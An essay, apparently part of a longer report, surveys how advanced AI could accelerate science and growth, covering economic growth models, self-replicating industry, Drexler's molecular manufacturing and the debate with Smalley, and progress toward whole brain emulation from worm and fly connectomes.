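AI has produced results fastest where a computer can check them. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. Two months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Only the matrix result was new knowledge, because the Olympiad problems already had solutions.

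Predictions and designs may be wrong about the world. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one year, but they add that it mainly predicts a protein's final shape and cannot replace experiments on how the protein interacts with other molecules.

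Laboratory tests show how many designs fail. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. That is impressive for whole genomes, but no one could have identified the 16 without growing them.

A few results have reached patients. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a 12-week trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, in 71 patients. AI had helped choose both the drug's target and its molecule, which shortened the search for the drug much more than its testing. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. Only 18 people received the highest dose, so larger trials have to confirm the benefit.

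### What the growth models predict

Economists disagree about whether faster research would lead to explosive economic growth. Some of the boldest forecasts are based on economic history. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson divided the past into three growth modes. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The two transitions made growth roughly 280 and 60 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two transitions are a very small sample, and nobody has direct measurements of a forager economy.

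The Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a jump in recent data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that computing could make growth explode only if it could replace other inputs easily enough. If that were happening, productivity growth would be speeding up, and capital, especially computers and software, would be earning a growing share of income. Most of his tests came out negative, and the trends that did point towards a singularity were so slow that it would be about a century away. His data ended before capable language models arrived, so the tests don't measure any effects of those models.

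Since then, several models have studied tasks that resist automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) recounts that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that such tasks could hold back growth for the whole economy, but that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more output from one task can make up for a shortage from another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

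| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid labour (33%) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 99% of the economy | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which makes the effect of even extreme automation look modest. The last two rows show how much the effect depends on that choice. They also apply to Karnofsky's worry that AI may be able to automate only 99% of research.

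The formula also keeps all workers and machines in their original tasks. If those freed by automation moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as anyone else, automating a third of the economy at σ = 0.3 would raise output by nearly 80% instead of about 20%. This would still be a one-time increase, not explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which better ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Such tasks might include running a kindergarten classroom or calming a patient with dementia.

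The historical figures behind the simulation are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how quickly companies had automated tasks, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their baseline, machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is double the true rate, the gap falls to 0.1 points. They call the draft preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

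Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates the intuition with computers. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. He considers faster growth "distinctly possible" but expects weak links to delay it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reads his argument as support for modest effects over that period.

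The case for explosive growth starts from the possibility that AI could remove the weak links altogether. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as today. Output less than doubles if a country doubles its machines but not its workers. If it can double its AI workers too, output doubles even with the same technology, and new ideas raise it further. They add that the AI workforce could grow very quickly, and that automating many tasks within a few years would itself raise output sharply. After examining nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, they conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident that it will happen.

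*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links. For example, Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. He cites their fastest scenario as reaching 13%.

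Economic output is also an imperfect measure of technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to farming, which once employed much of the American workforce and now produces less than 1% of the country's output. Its share shrank because farming became so productive that food got cheap. Some fields could likewise make a century's worth of progress while measured growth rose only slightly, so Jones's forecasts do not rule out a century of technological progress in a decade.

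### Robots that build robots

An *industrial explosion* would be rapid growth in the physical economy. Factories today need workers, so a shortage of people eventually limits how many can be built. If AI could run the factories and robots could do the manual work, factories could produce more factories, along with the mines, power plants and chips they need.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. In one of their examples, an automated factory takes two years to build another. If three-quarters of the factories are building more factories, their number rises by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

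Their faster estimate is based on how quickly a robot could earn back its price. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. Working around the clock, it might do five times the hours of an employee paid $50,000 a year, which would be worth $250,000. After $25,000 for electricity and upkeep, it would pay for itself in under six months. This is a reasonable estimate of what the first robots could earn, but their earnings would fall as millions of others competed for the same work. The income also couldn't buy more robots faster than factories could make them.

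MacAskill and Moorhouse look to biology for an upper limit on how fast industry could grow. Fruit flies have brains, limbs and digestion, and in ideal conditions their total mass can double in less than a week, so physics allows complex machines to reproduce this quickly. But flies eat ready-made food, whereas an industrial robot needs refined metals and microchips.

Energy would not stop growth early. People use about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, so a hundredfold increase would bring that to only 1%. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans would supply that much, but their figure leaves out losses in the panels. If panels turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would have to cover about 7% of the oceans. If energy use doubled every two and a half years, it would grow a hundredfold in about 17 years.

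Copper might run short sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this much solar power would need 20 billion tonnes with today's panels, about three times all known and expected deposits. The continental crust contains about 1,300 trillion tonnes, so the panels would need only about 0.0015% of it. (The paper gives a tenth of that total, apparently because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes.) But miners would have to process about 17,000 tonnes of average rock for each tonne of copper. The expansion would therefore first require much better mining, or designs that use aluminium or other substitutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such improvements, and note that high prices have usually led people to find more of a scarce mineral or replace it.

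On Earth, heat sets a later limit. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. Today's energy use would have to double about twelve times to reach that point.

The first robots would also need human builders and human permission, so the early doublings would probably be the slowest. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to weaken the effect of regulation, because a country that allowed fast growth could soon have most of the world's industry.

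### Would every important technology arrive eventually?

Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), does not depend on the speed of progress. He proposes that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A civilisation with nearly all of these capabilities has reached *technological maturity*.

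If the conjecture is true, a forecaster can reason about the far future without knowing when each invention will come. They need only show that a technology is physically possible and would be important. They can't use the conjecture to predict when technologies will arrive or in what order, although the order could matter a great deal if a weapon arrived before the defence against it.

Past delays don't refute Bostrom's conjecture. Amodei lists nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but spread much less than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. Bostrom can reply that the capability exists, or that people may return to it. This makes the conjecture hard to test, since no delay, however long, would count against it.

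If research continues forever but the number of researchers never rises above today's, the growth equation with MacAskill and Moorhouse's values implies that technology takes about 140 years to double in productivity and more than 8,000 years to improve tenfold. If research effort keeps growing by 4% a year, the tenfold improvement takes about 180 years. Productivity is only a rough guide to which inventions exist, but the calculation suggests that a civilisation could do research without a break and still be very far from maturity for thousands of years. Without a growing population, a civilisation would need something like automated science to reach maturity sooner.

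The conjecture could fail in two other ways. A technology might be physically possible but have no workable route to it, for instance because a necessary experiment needs an accelerator too large for anyone to build. Or a civilisation might permanently ban one technology while continuing to research others. Today a ban would have to hold in every country, and any country that broke it might gain an advantage. A world government able to enforce its rules everywhere could maintain a ban for much longer.

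## Could machines build things atom by atom?

Molecular manufacturing means making products by using nanoscale machines to place molecules or atoms in chosen positions. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, about the width of seven carbon atoms. Advocates argue physical law allows molecular manufacturing. If they are right, Bostrom's conjecture implies that a civilisation that keeps doing research will eventually achieve it. Researchers can already add and remove single atoms at chosen places, but nobody has built a machine that makes large objects this way.

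### From Feynman to *Nanosystems*

In a 1959 talk, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that people might eventually arrange atoms one by one. He also imagined machines that build smaller machines.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed starting from biology. Cells already contain molecular machines made of protein. In *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), he argued that people who learned to design proteins could build machines that position reactive molecules with atomic precision.

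Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* followed in 1986. In a later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, he classes flint tools and silicon chips as products of "bulk technology", because their makers handle atoms in huge groups. Even a transistor in a microcircuit held trillions of atoms. The book's central idea was the *assembler*, a microscopic robot arm that would control where molecules react and could build copies of itself.

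Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his MIT doctoral thesis, described a desktop factory containing such arms and calculated how well they might work.

### Inside a molecular factory

Freitas and Merkle (2004), two advocates of the technology, describe Drexler's factory in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Small organic molecules enter in solution. Receptors that each fit one kind of molecule sort them and turn them to face the same way.
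2. Machines in a chemically inert interior attach each molecule to a larger handle, which turns it into a reactive tool.
3. A conveyor or robot arm presses the tool against a chosen spot on the workpiece. A few atoms bond to the workpiece, and the empty tool goes back for reloading.
4. Conveyor systems repeat fixed operations to make standard blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Programmable arms then join the blocks into larger and larger parts.

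In a flask, molecules collide at random, and chemists have to rely on some parts of a molecule being more reactive than others. The factory would instead keep reactive molecules apart until they reached the right place.

Drexler's design has ten stages, with larger and slower machines at each one. In a simpler arrangement that Freitas and Merkle also describe, each stage joins eight cubes into one that is twice as wide. About 30 stages would take a product from a nanometre to a metre.

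The table gives some of the performance figures in *Nanosystems*, as Open Philanthropy lists them, and what each one depends on.

| Figure | In everyday terms | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positioning to about 0.1 nanometres | Less than the width of a carbon atom | Arms stiff enough to resist thermal vibration |
| Over a million operations per second for each device | One every microsecond | Reactions that finish quickly and almost always go the right way |
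| A 1 kg object in under 10,000 seconds | Less than 2.8 hours | About 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once, if each operation adds one carbon atom |
| Parts with a tensile strength above 50 billion pascals | Roughly 20 times as strong as strong steel wire | Nearly flawless materials similar to diamond |
| Production equipment that doubles in under 10,000 seconds | Less than 2.8 hours | A factory that can make all its own parts |

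Small machines can work quickly because their parts travel short distances. An arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, can make a million times as many movements per second.

Precision depends on stiffness because heat makes every part vibrate. The typical displacement of an arm's tip is √(kT/s), where kT is the thermal energy and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a typical displacement of about 0.02 nanometres, and the tip would be off by at least 0.1 nanometres in a given direction about once in a million placements. At 25 newtons per metre, an error that large would occur about once in a hundred trillion placements. Drexler's designs therefore use short, thick arms, which are stiffer than long, thin ones.

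Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler expected mature systems to make one error in 10¹⁵ operations. His simplest diamond-building assembler, with about 20 million atoms, could tolerate an error rate of one in 10⁸. If each atom took one operation, an assembler built at that rate would have about an 82% chance of having no errors. A kilogram of diamond has about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so even one error in 10¹⁵ operations would leave 50 billion of them misplaced. Large products would need spare components and designs that tolerate faults.

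### Factories that make factories

A single arm placing a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram of carbon. Making useful amounts of material would therefore require enormous numbers of arms, and the only plausible way to get them is for the machines to make more machines. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares this to growing potatoes, which contain intricate molecular machinery but cost less than a dollar a pound because they make more potatoes.

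Suppose a one-gram system doubles its mass every hour. It weighs about a kilogram after 10 hours, just over a tonne after 20, and more than a thousand tonnes after 30.

Raw materials, energy and heat would limit this growth. If making each kilogram gave off 10 megajoules of heat, roughly a third as much as burning a kilogram of coal, a one-tonne system would have to shed about 2.8 megawatts to double in an hour. A thousand-tonne system would have to shed 2.8 gigawatts, about the electrical output of three large nuclear reactors.

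The copying time is also uncertain. Szabo (1994), a computer scientist, points out that Drexler estimated it from general considerations such as how freely and quickly the arms could move. Such an estimate can leave out the time a real factory would spend on testing, repairs and jammed parts.

In *Engines of Creation*, as Freitas and Merkle recount, Drexler imagined a free-floating replicator of a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second, and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If the atoms were carbon and supplies never ran out, its descendants would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and more than the Earth after about 38. This runaway replication became known as the "grey goo" scenario.

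Some bacteria can double every 20 minutes. At that rate they too would outweigh the Earth within two days, but they run out of food first. A replicator that could live on soil or plants would face fewer limits than one that needed purified chemicals, but it would also be much harder to design. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that grey goo could not happen by accident. His later factory design has no free-roaming parts and would stop without its feedstock. He and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of the technology, thought that deliberately building runaway replicators was physically possible, but that other dangers were more likely. For example, a small group with such a factory might be able to mass-produce weapons cheaply.

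### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of these ideas was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, he wrote that putting every atom in place "would require magic fingers". He argued that an assembler would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its fingers would be too fat to fit. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off in the right place.

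Drexler and Smalley debated this in letters published by the chemistry magazine *C&EN* in December 2003 (Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). Drexler replied that he had never proposed mechanical fingers that hold individual atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes, the machines that make proteins in cells, control reactions without holding each atom separately. Atoms in a reactive molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to position the molecule.

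Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said the enzyme would need water. He argued that biology cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials on which modern technology depends. If Drexler had in mind enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, Smalley asked what it was.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would replace the water and random motion of a cell, and chemical groups around the reaction site could reproduce the effects of a solvent. If a reaction gave the wrong product, designers would choose different conditions or a different target.

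Smalley was not persuaded. He argued that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but not the one you want, because many atoms have to move together along a particular path. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley was also wrong to say that enzymes work only in water, since chemists had been running some of them in organic solvents since the 1980s. But his last objection doesn't depend on either point. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build things by positioning reactive molecules, but not that stiff machines can do it in a vacuum with diamond. Only experiments could show how many reactions would work, and very few had been done by 2003.

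### The 2006 review

The US National Academies examined the question at the request of Congress in *A Matter of Size* (National Research Council, 2006). The committee first considered self-assembly, in which molecules in a fluid join by themselves because their shapes fit. It judged this feasible for materials and moderately complex devices, but noted that simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. If each of 1,000 parts has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, only 37% of the products come out perfect. With 10,000 parts, only about one product in 22,000 does.

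The committee was less certain about factories like Drexler's. It said his arguments used accepted science but described devices nobody could yet build. Researchers can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to make it. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, or how fast, accurate and efficient they could become. It recommended funding experiments that would test the theory.

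So the review neither endorsed molecular manufacturing nor identified a specific flaw in it. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying in a report that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy notes that the report's brief discussion seemed to concern the earlier idea of free-moving assemblers, so the criticism may not apply to a factory.

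### What researchers have built

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves an extremely sharp needle over a surface and can push, remove or deposit atoms with it. IBM researchers used one to spell out the company's name in single atoms. Most early experiments moved weakly bound atoms that stayed in place only near absolute zero. By 2004, Australian researchers had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, where much stronger bonds hold them.

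Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes recent experiments by the company CBN Nano Technologies that come closer to Drexler's proposal. The researchers fix specially designed molecules to a surface and lower a piece of silicon onto them, instead of relying on a needle whose exact tip is unknown. Each molecule is a tool for one operation and can also image the site.

In the first of these experiments, published in 2025, the tools removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts, using mechanical contact and no voltage. In 2026, the researchers reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites with more than 90% success. They then attached one pair to another, but the longest carbon chain had only four atoms.

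A third experiment addresses Smalley's last objection. One tool sometimes deposited carbon, as intended, and sometimes pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The researchers changed the tool's central atom and shortened its legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at −196 °C. They also found and removed an atom that an earlier step had left in the wrong place. Smalley was right that pushing molecules together can cause the wrong reaction, but in this case redesigning the tool solved the problem.

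Even after 163 successes in a row, we can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 2%, while Drexler's simplest assembler needs a rate of one in 10⁸. If each step succeeded 96% of the time, fewer than 3% of 100-step sequences would finish without an error. Checking and repairing each step could correct some errors but would slow the work. Biostasis, which promotes cryonics, has a stake in the technology, and Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of the experimental papers, so it would be valuable for independent laboratories to repeat the results.

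DNA strands pair up predictably, so researchers can design strands that fold themselves into a chosen shape. In 2006, Paul Rothemund of Caltech used about 200 short strands to fold a long one into flat shapes roughly 100 nanometres across. By 2018, a group in Munich had built a 25-nanometre DNA arm that an electric field could swing to a new position within milliseconds.

Self-assembly makes enormous numbers of copies at once. Drexler (2015) proposed using it to build the first positioning machines, with frames 50 to 100 nanometres wide, and calculated that a milligram of material would yield about a trillion of them. They would work in liquid, activating chosen sites on a product while building blocks floated in. But DNA is floppy, and the points a designer can address on a folded DNA sheet are about 6 nanometres apart, roughly the width of 40 carbon atoms. Scanning probes can target a single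 atom but do only one operation at a time.

Protein design, the route that Drexler proposed in 1981, has probably advanced the most, largely because of AI. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2025, his group reported enzymes designed from scratch that break a common type of chemical bond in several steps, as natural enzymes do. These enzymes are useful catalysts, but they are still soft molecules that work in water.

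Artificial machines that build molecules are also much slower than natural ones. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester made one that joined three amino acids in a set order, taking about 12 hours for each. A ribosome can add around 20 a second.

### What would a superintelligence add?

Much of the remaining work is design, which more thinking could speed up. A factory needs thousands of kinds of parts that work together, and instructions for making each of them. The products would need designing too. The Foresight Institute mentions, for example, a laptop with a billion processors.

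A superintelligence could also search through vast numbers of tool molecules by simulation, and its calculations would not have to be perfect. At room temperature, the error rate is about one in 10¹⁵ if the wrong reaction needs about 0.9 electronvolts more energy than the right one, roughly a quarter of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond. Miscalculating that difference by 0.1 electronvolts would change the error rate about fiftyfold, but a designer could allow for this by choosing reactions with a larger energy difference, if enough of them exist.

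Experiments would still be needed to learn how real surfaces behave, which defects they have and how tools wear out. The first factory is especially difficult because no factory exists to build it. Drexler expects soft machines in liquid to build better ones, which would eventually build stiff machines that work with diamond. Each generation has to work before it can build the next, so these experiments would have to happen in sequence. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes a factory in enough detail to estimate its mass, volume and power needs, but it assumes that the basic chemistry works, which only experiments can show.

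However, the experiments could be quick compared with those in medicine. A reaction takes far less than a second, and most of the time is spent making tools, preparing surfaces and inspecting results. Robots could do much of this in parallel, so a superintelligence with good laboratories might get through the early generations much faster than people would.

Chemistry may rule out some products. Every partly built structure has to hold its shape until the next piece arrives, and some would rearrange themselves first. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would work only with a limited range of materials. Drexler accepts that no machine could make every possible object. These limits would matter little if machines could still make strong materials, motors and computers.

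The physicist Richard Jones raised a more serious doubt about whether soft machines could ever build hard ones. If they can't, and scanning probes remain too slow, even a superintelligence might be limited to something closer to engineered biology. Its machines could still copy themselves and make drugs or complex materials, but they would probably need water and could not reach the speeds and strengths described in *Nanosystems*.

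## Could a human mind be run on a computer?

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, would copy a particular brain into software. Nobody has done this for any animal. The usual plan relies on better versions of existing laboratory tools, though molecular machines might help with scanning.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out this plan in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report based partly on a workshop of experts in Oxford. It has four parts:

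1. **Scan the brain.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. This destroys the brain. The finest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images have to show details of about 5 nanometres.
2. **Turn the images into a model.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimates how each cell behaves.
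3. **Run the model.** A computer updates the state of every part thousands of times a second.
4. **Give it a body and surroundings.** These can be virtual or robotic. A convincing virtual world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what the brain itself needs.

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal causes as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

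To emulate a brain, engineers would need to know what its parts are and how each part affects the others, but not how the brain produces thought. This works only if the emulation can leave out details below some level without losing anything important. A program can reproduce a processor's logic without tracking its electrons, for example, but a simulation of a turbulent fluid can't ignore small swirls, because they change the large ones. If brains resemble turbulence in this respect, emulation may be impossible in practice.

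The table gives the roadmap's estimates for a human brain at several levels of detail. The last column shows when Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough computing power, first on optimistic and then on cautious assumptions.

| What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
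| Each neuron's firing and each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

Most workshop participants expected one of the three middle rows to be enough, but the computing power for these rows differs by a factor of ten million. (The roadmap's own inputs for the second row multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times its stated total.)

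The forecast date for a billion-dollar machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second was 2008 under the optimistic assumptions and 2023 under the cautious ones. The American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022 and cost about $600 million, so the cautious forecast was about right.

### Why the worm's wiring diagram was not enough

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or *connectome*, after some 15 years of work. The diagram showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles. Forty years later, no computer model reproduces everything the worm does.

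A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how each responds to its inputs. White's team also pieced the diagram together from several worms, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Many of the worm's signals also travel outside the synapses, as small molecules called neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that stimulated individual neurons and measured the effects across more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes that the wiring diagram suggested.

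OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that could crawl, but its nervous system received no feedback from its body. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added this feedback and reproduced the zigzag path that worms take as they follow a chemical trail. It included only 136 neurons, and the wiring diagram alone would not have produced the behaviour. Its developers had to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

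### Flies and mice

In 2024, a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a very simple model. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the type of chemical messenger determines whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other. They tuned only one number, the overall strength of a synapse.

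The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, including which neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to feed. This is good evidence that wiring carries much of the information an emulation needs, at least in flies. But the tests concentrated on feeding and antennae cleaning, two behaviors whose circuits biologists already understood well. The model also had no body, its neurons stayed silent until something stimulated them, and it could not learn.

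Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, works at Eon Systems, a start-up that gave the model a virtual body in March 2026. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), the program passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds, and a few neurons control turning, forward speed and feeding. The virtual fly walked, cleaned itself and drank from a bowl.

Much of this movement came from the body software. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that the scan covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons and instead connected the brain's signals to ready-made movement patterns. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let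 It Control Virtual Body* gives the model's accuracy as 95%, and Cuarto Poder gives 91%. Both figures appear to describe the 2024 tests, which did not involve a body.

A more complete map, published in September 2026, covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord), including the connections between them. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of manual checking. Within two days of the map's publication, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra had used it to fly a virtual insect in the video game Minecraft. 新智元 took this as a sign that hobbyists would soon be able to do whole brain emulation.

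The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) disagrees, concluding in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies." He looked at similar demonstrations and found that most of those with available code do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. One fly that appeared to play a rhythm game made little use of what it saw and could not play other songs.

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, so they can compare wiring with function. By January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of the nerve fibres. Nobody has reproduced any behaviour from the map, and a small piece of cortex could not produce much behaviour without the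 rest of the brain.

Some simulations approach the human brain in size, but they use simplified neurons and have no human connectome to follow. They mainly test whether computers can handle a network that large.

### Scaling up to a human brain

Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall another 8,600-fold. The earlier 165-fold fall took about 40 years, and at that rate this one would take about 70 more.

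The images would also need a lot of storage. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex produced more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 million petabytes. The best compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would still leave around 20,000 petabytes. The report estimates that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes. A human brain is almost 3,000 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take more than 100,000.

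Running the finished model looks easier than building it. The report allows 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron. If human neurons needed the same amount, a model of the whole brain would fit in the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 current AI chips. AI companies already run larger clusters. Sending signals between the chips quickly enough would be harder than doing the calculations.

The least certain step is working out what each neuron does from how it looks. Researchers can't yet record more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and they are unlikely to come close in a living human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose recording neural activity in small animals, then mapping the same animals' brains to learn how structure predicts function, and applying the result to larger brains. This approach may also require new scanning methods, because electron microscopes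 reveal little about the molecules in a synapse. One promising method swells brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can see its synapses, and can label particular proteins at the same time.

### Would uploads come before or after other advanced AI?

Most of this work suits automated science. AI systems could trace neurons, design microscopes and run thousands of animal experiments in parallel. Human progress is slow, partly because fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Developers of ordinary AI also have an easier task, since they can use any design that works, whereas an emulation has to match one particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised in 2008 that AI might arrive first. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its fly demonstration, but there is little evidence so far to expect this.

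Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) explores what would happen if emulations, or "ems", came first. He assumes that companies can copy ems cheaply and that the market is competitive and lightly regulated. Suppose a skilled worker earns $50 an hour and running an em with the same skills costs $5. Employers would profit from adding copies until competition pushed the wage down to about $5. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, chosen for their productivity. Ordinary people could no longer earn a living from work and would depend on investments or support from others.

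An em could copy itself in the morning, give the copy a task and end or retire it in the evening. An em could also run faster for a proportionate increase in cost. Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human, which would give it almost three years of thinking time each day. He thinks the economy might double every month or so, and that the era of ems might last only a year or two.

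Governments could prevent much of this by limiting copies or guaranteeing them a minimum income. Hanson's best reply is that places with fewer restrictions would grow much faster, and that employers need only a few people who are willing to be copied. His assumption that ems come first now looks doubtful, but his argument about wages doesn't depend on it. The same competition would affect any AI that could do a person's job and was cheap to copy.

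### Would an upload be conscious?

The roadmap treats consciousness and personal identity as separate tests of success and leaves open whether an upload would pass either. An upload could do a person's job, and even convince their friends that it was them, without anyone knowing whether it had experiences.

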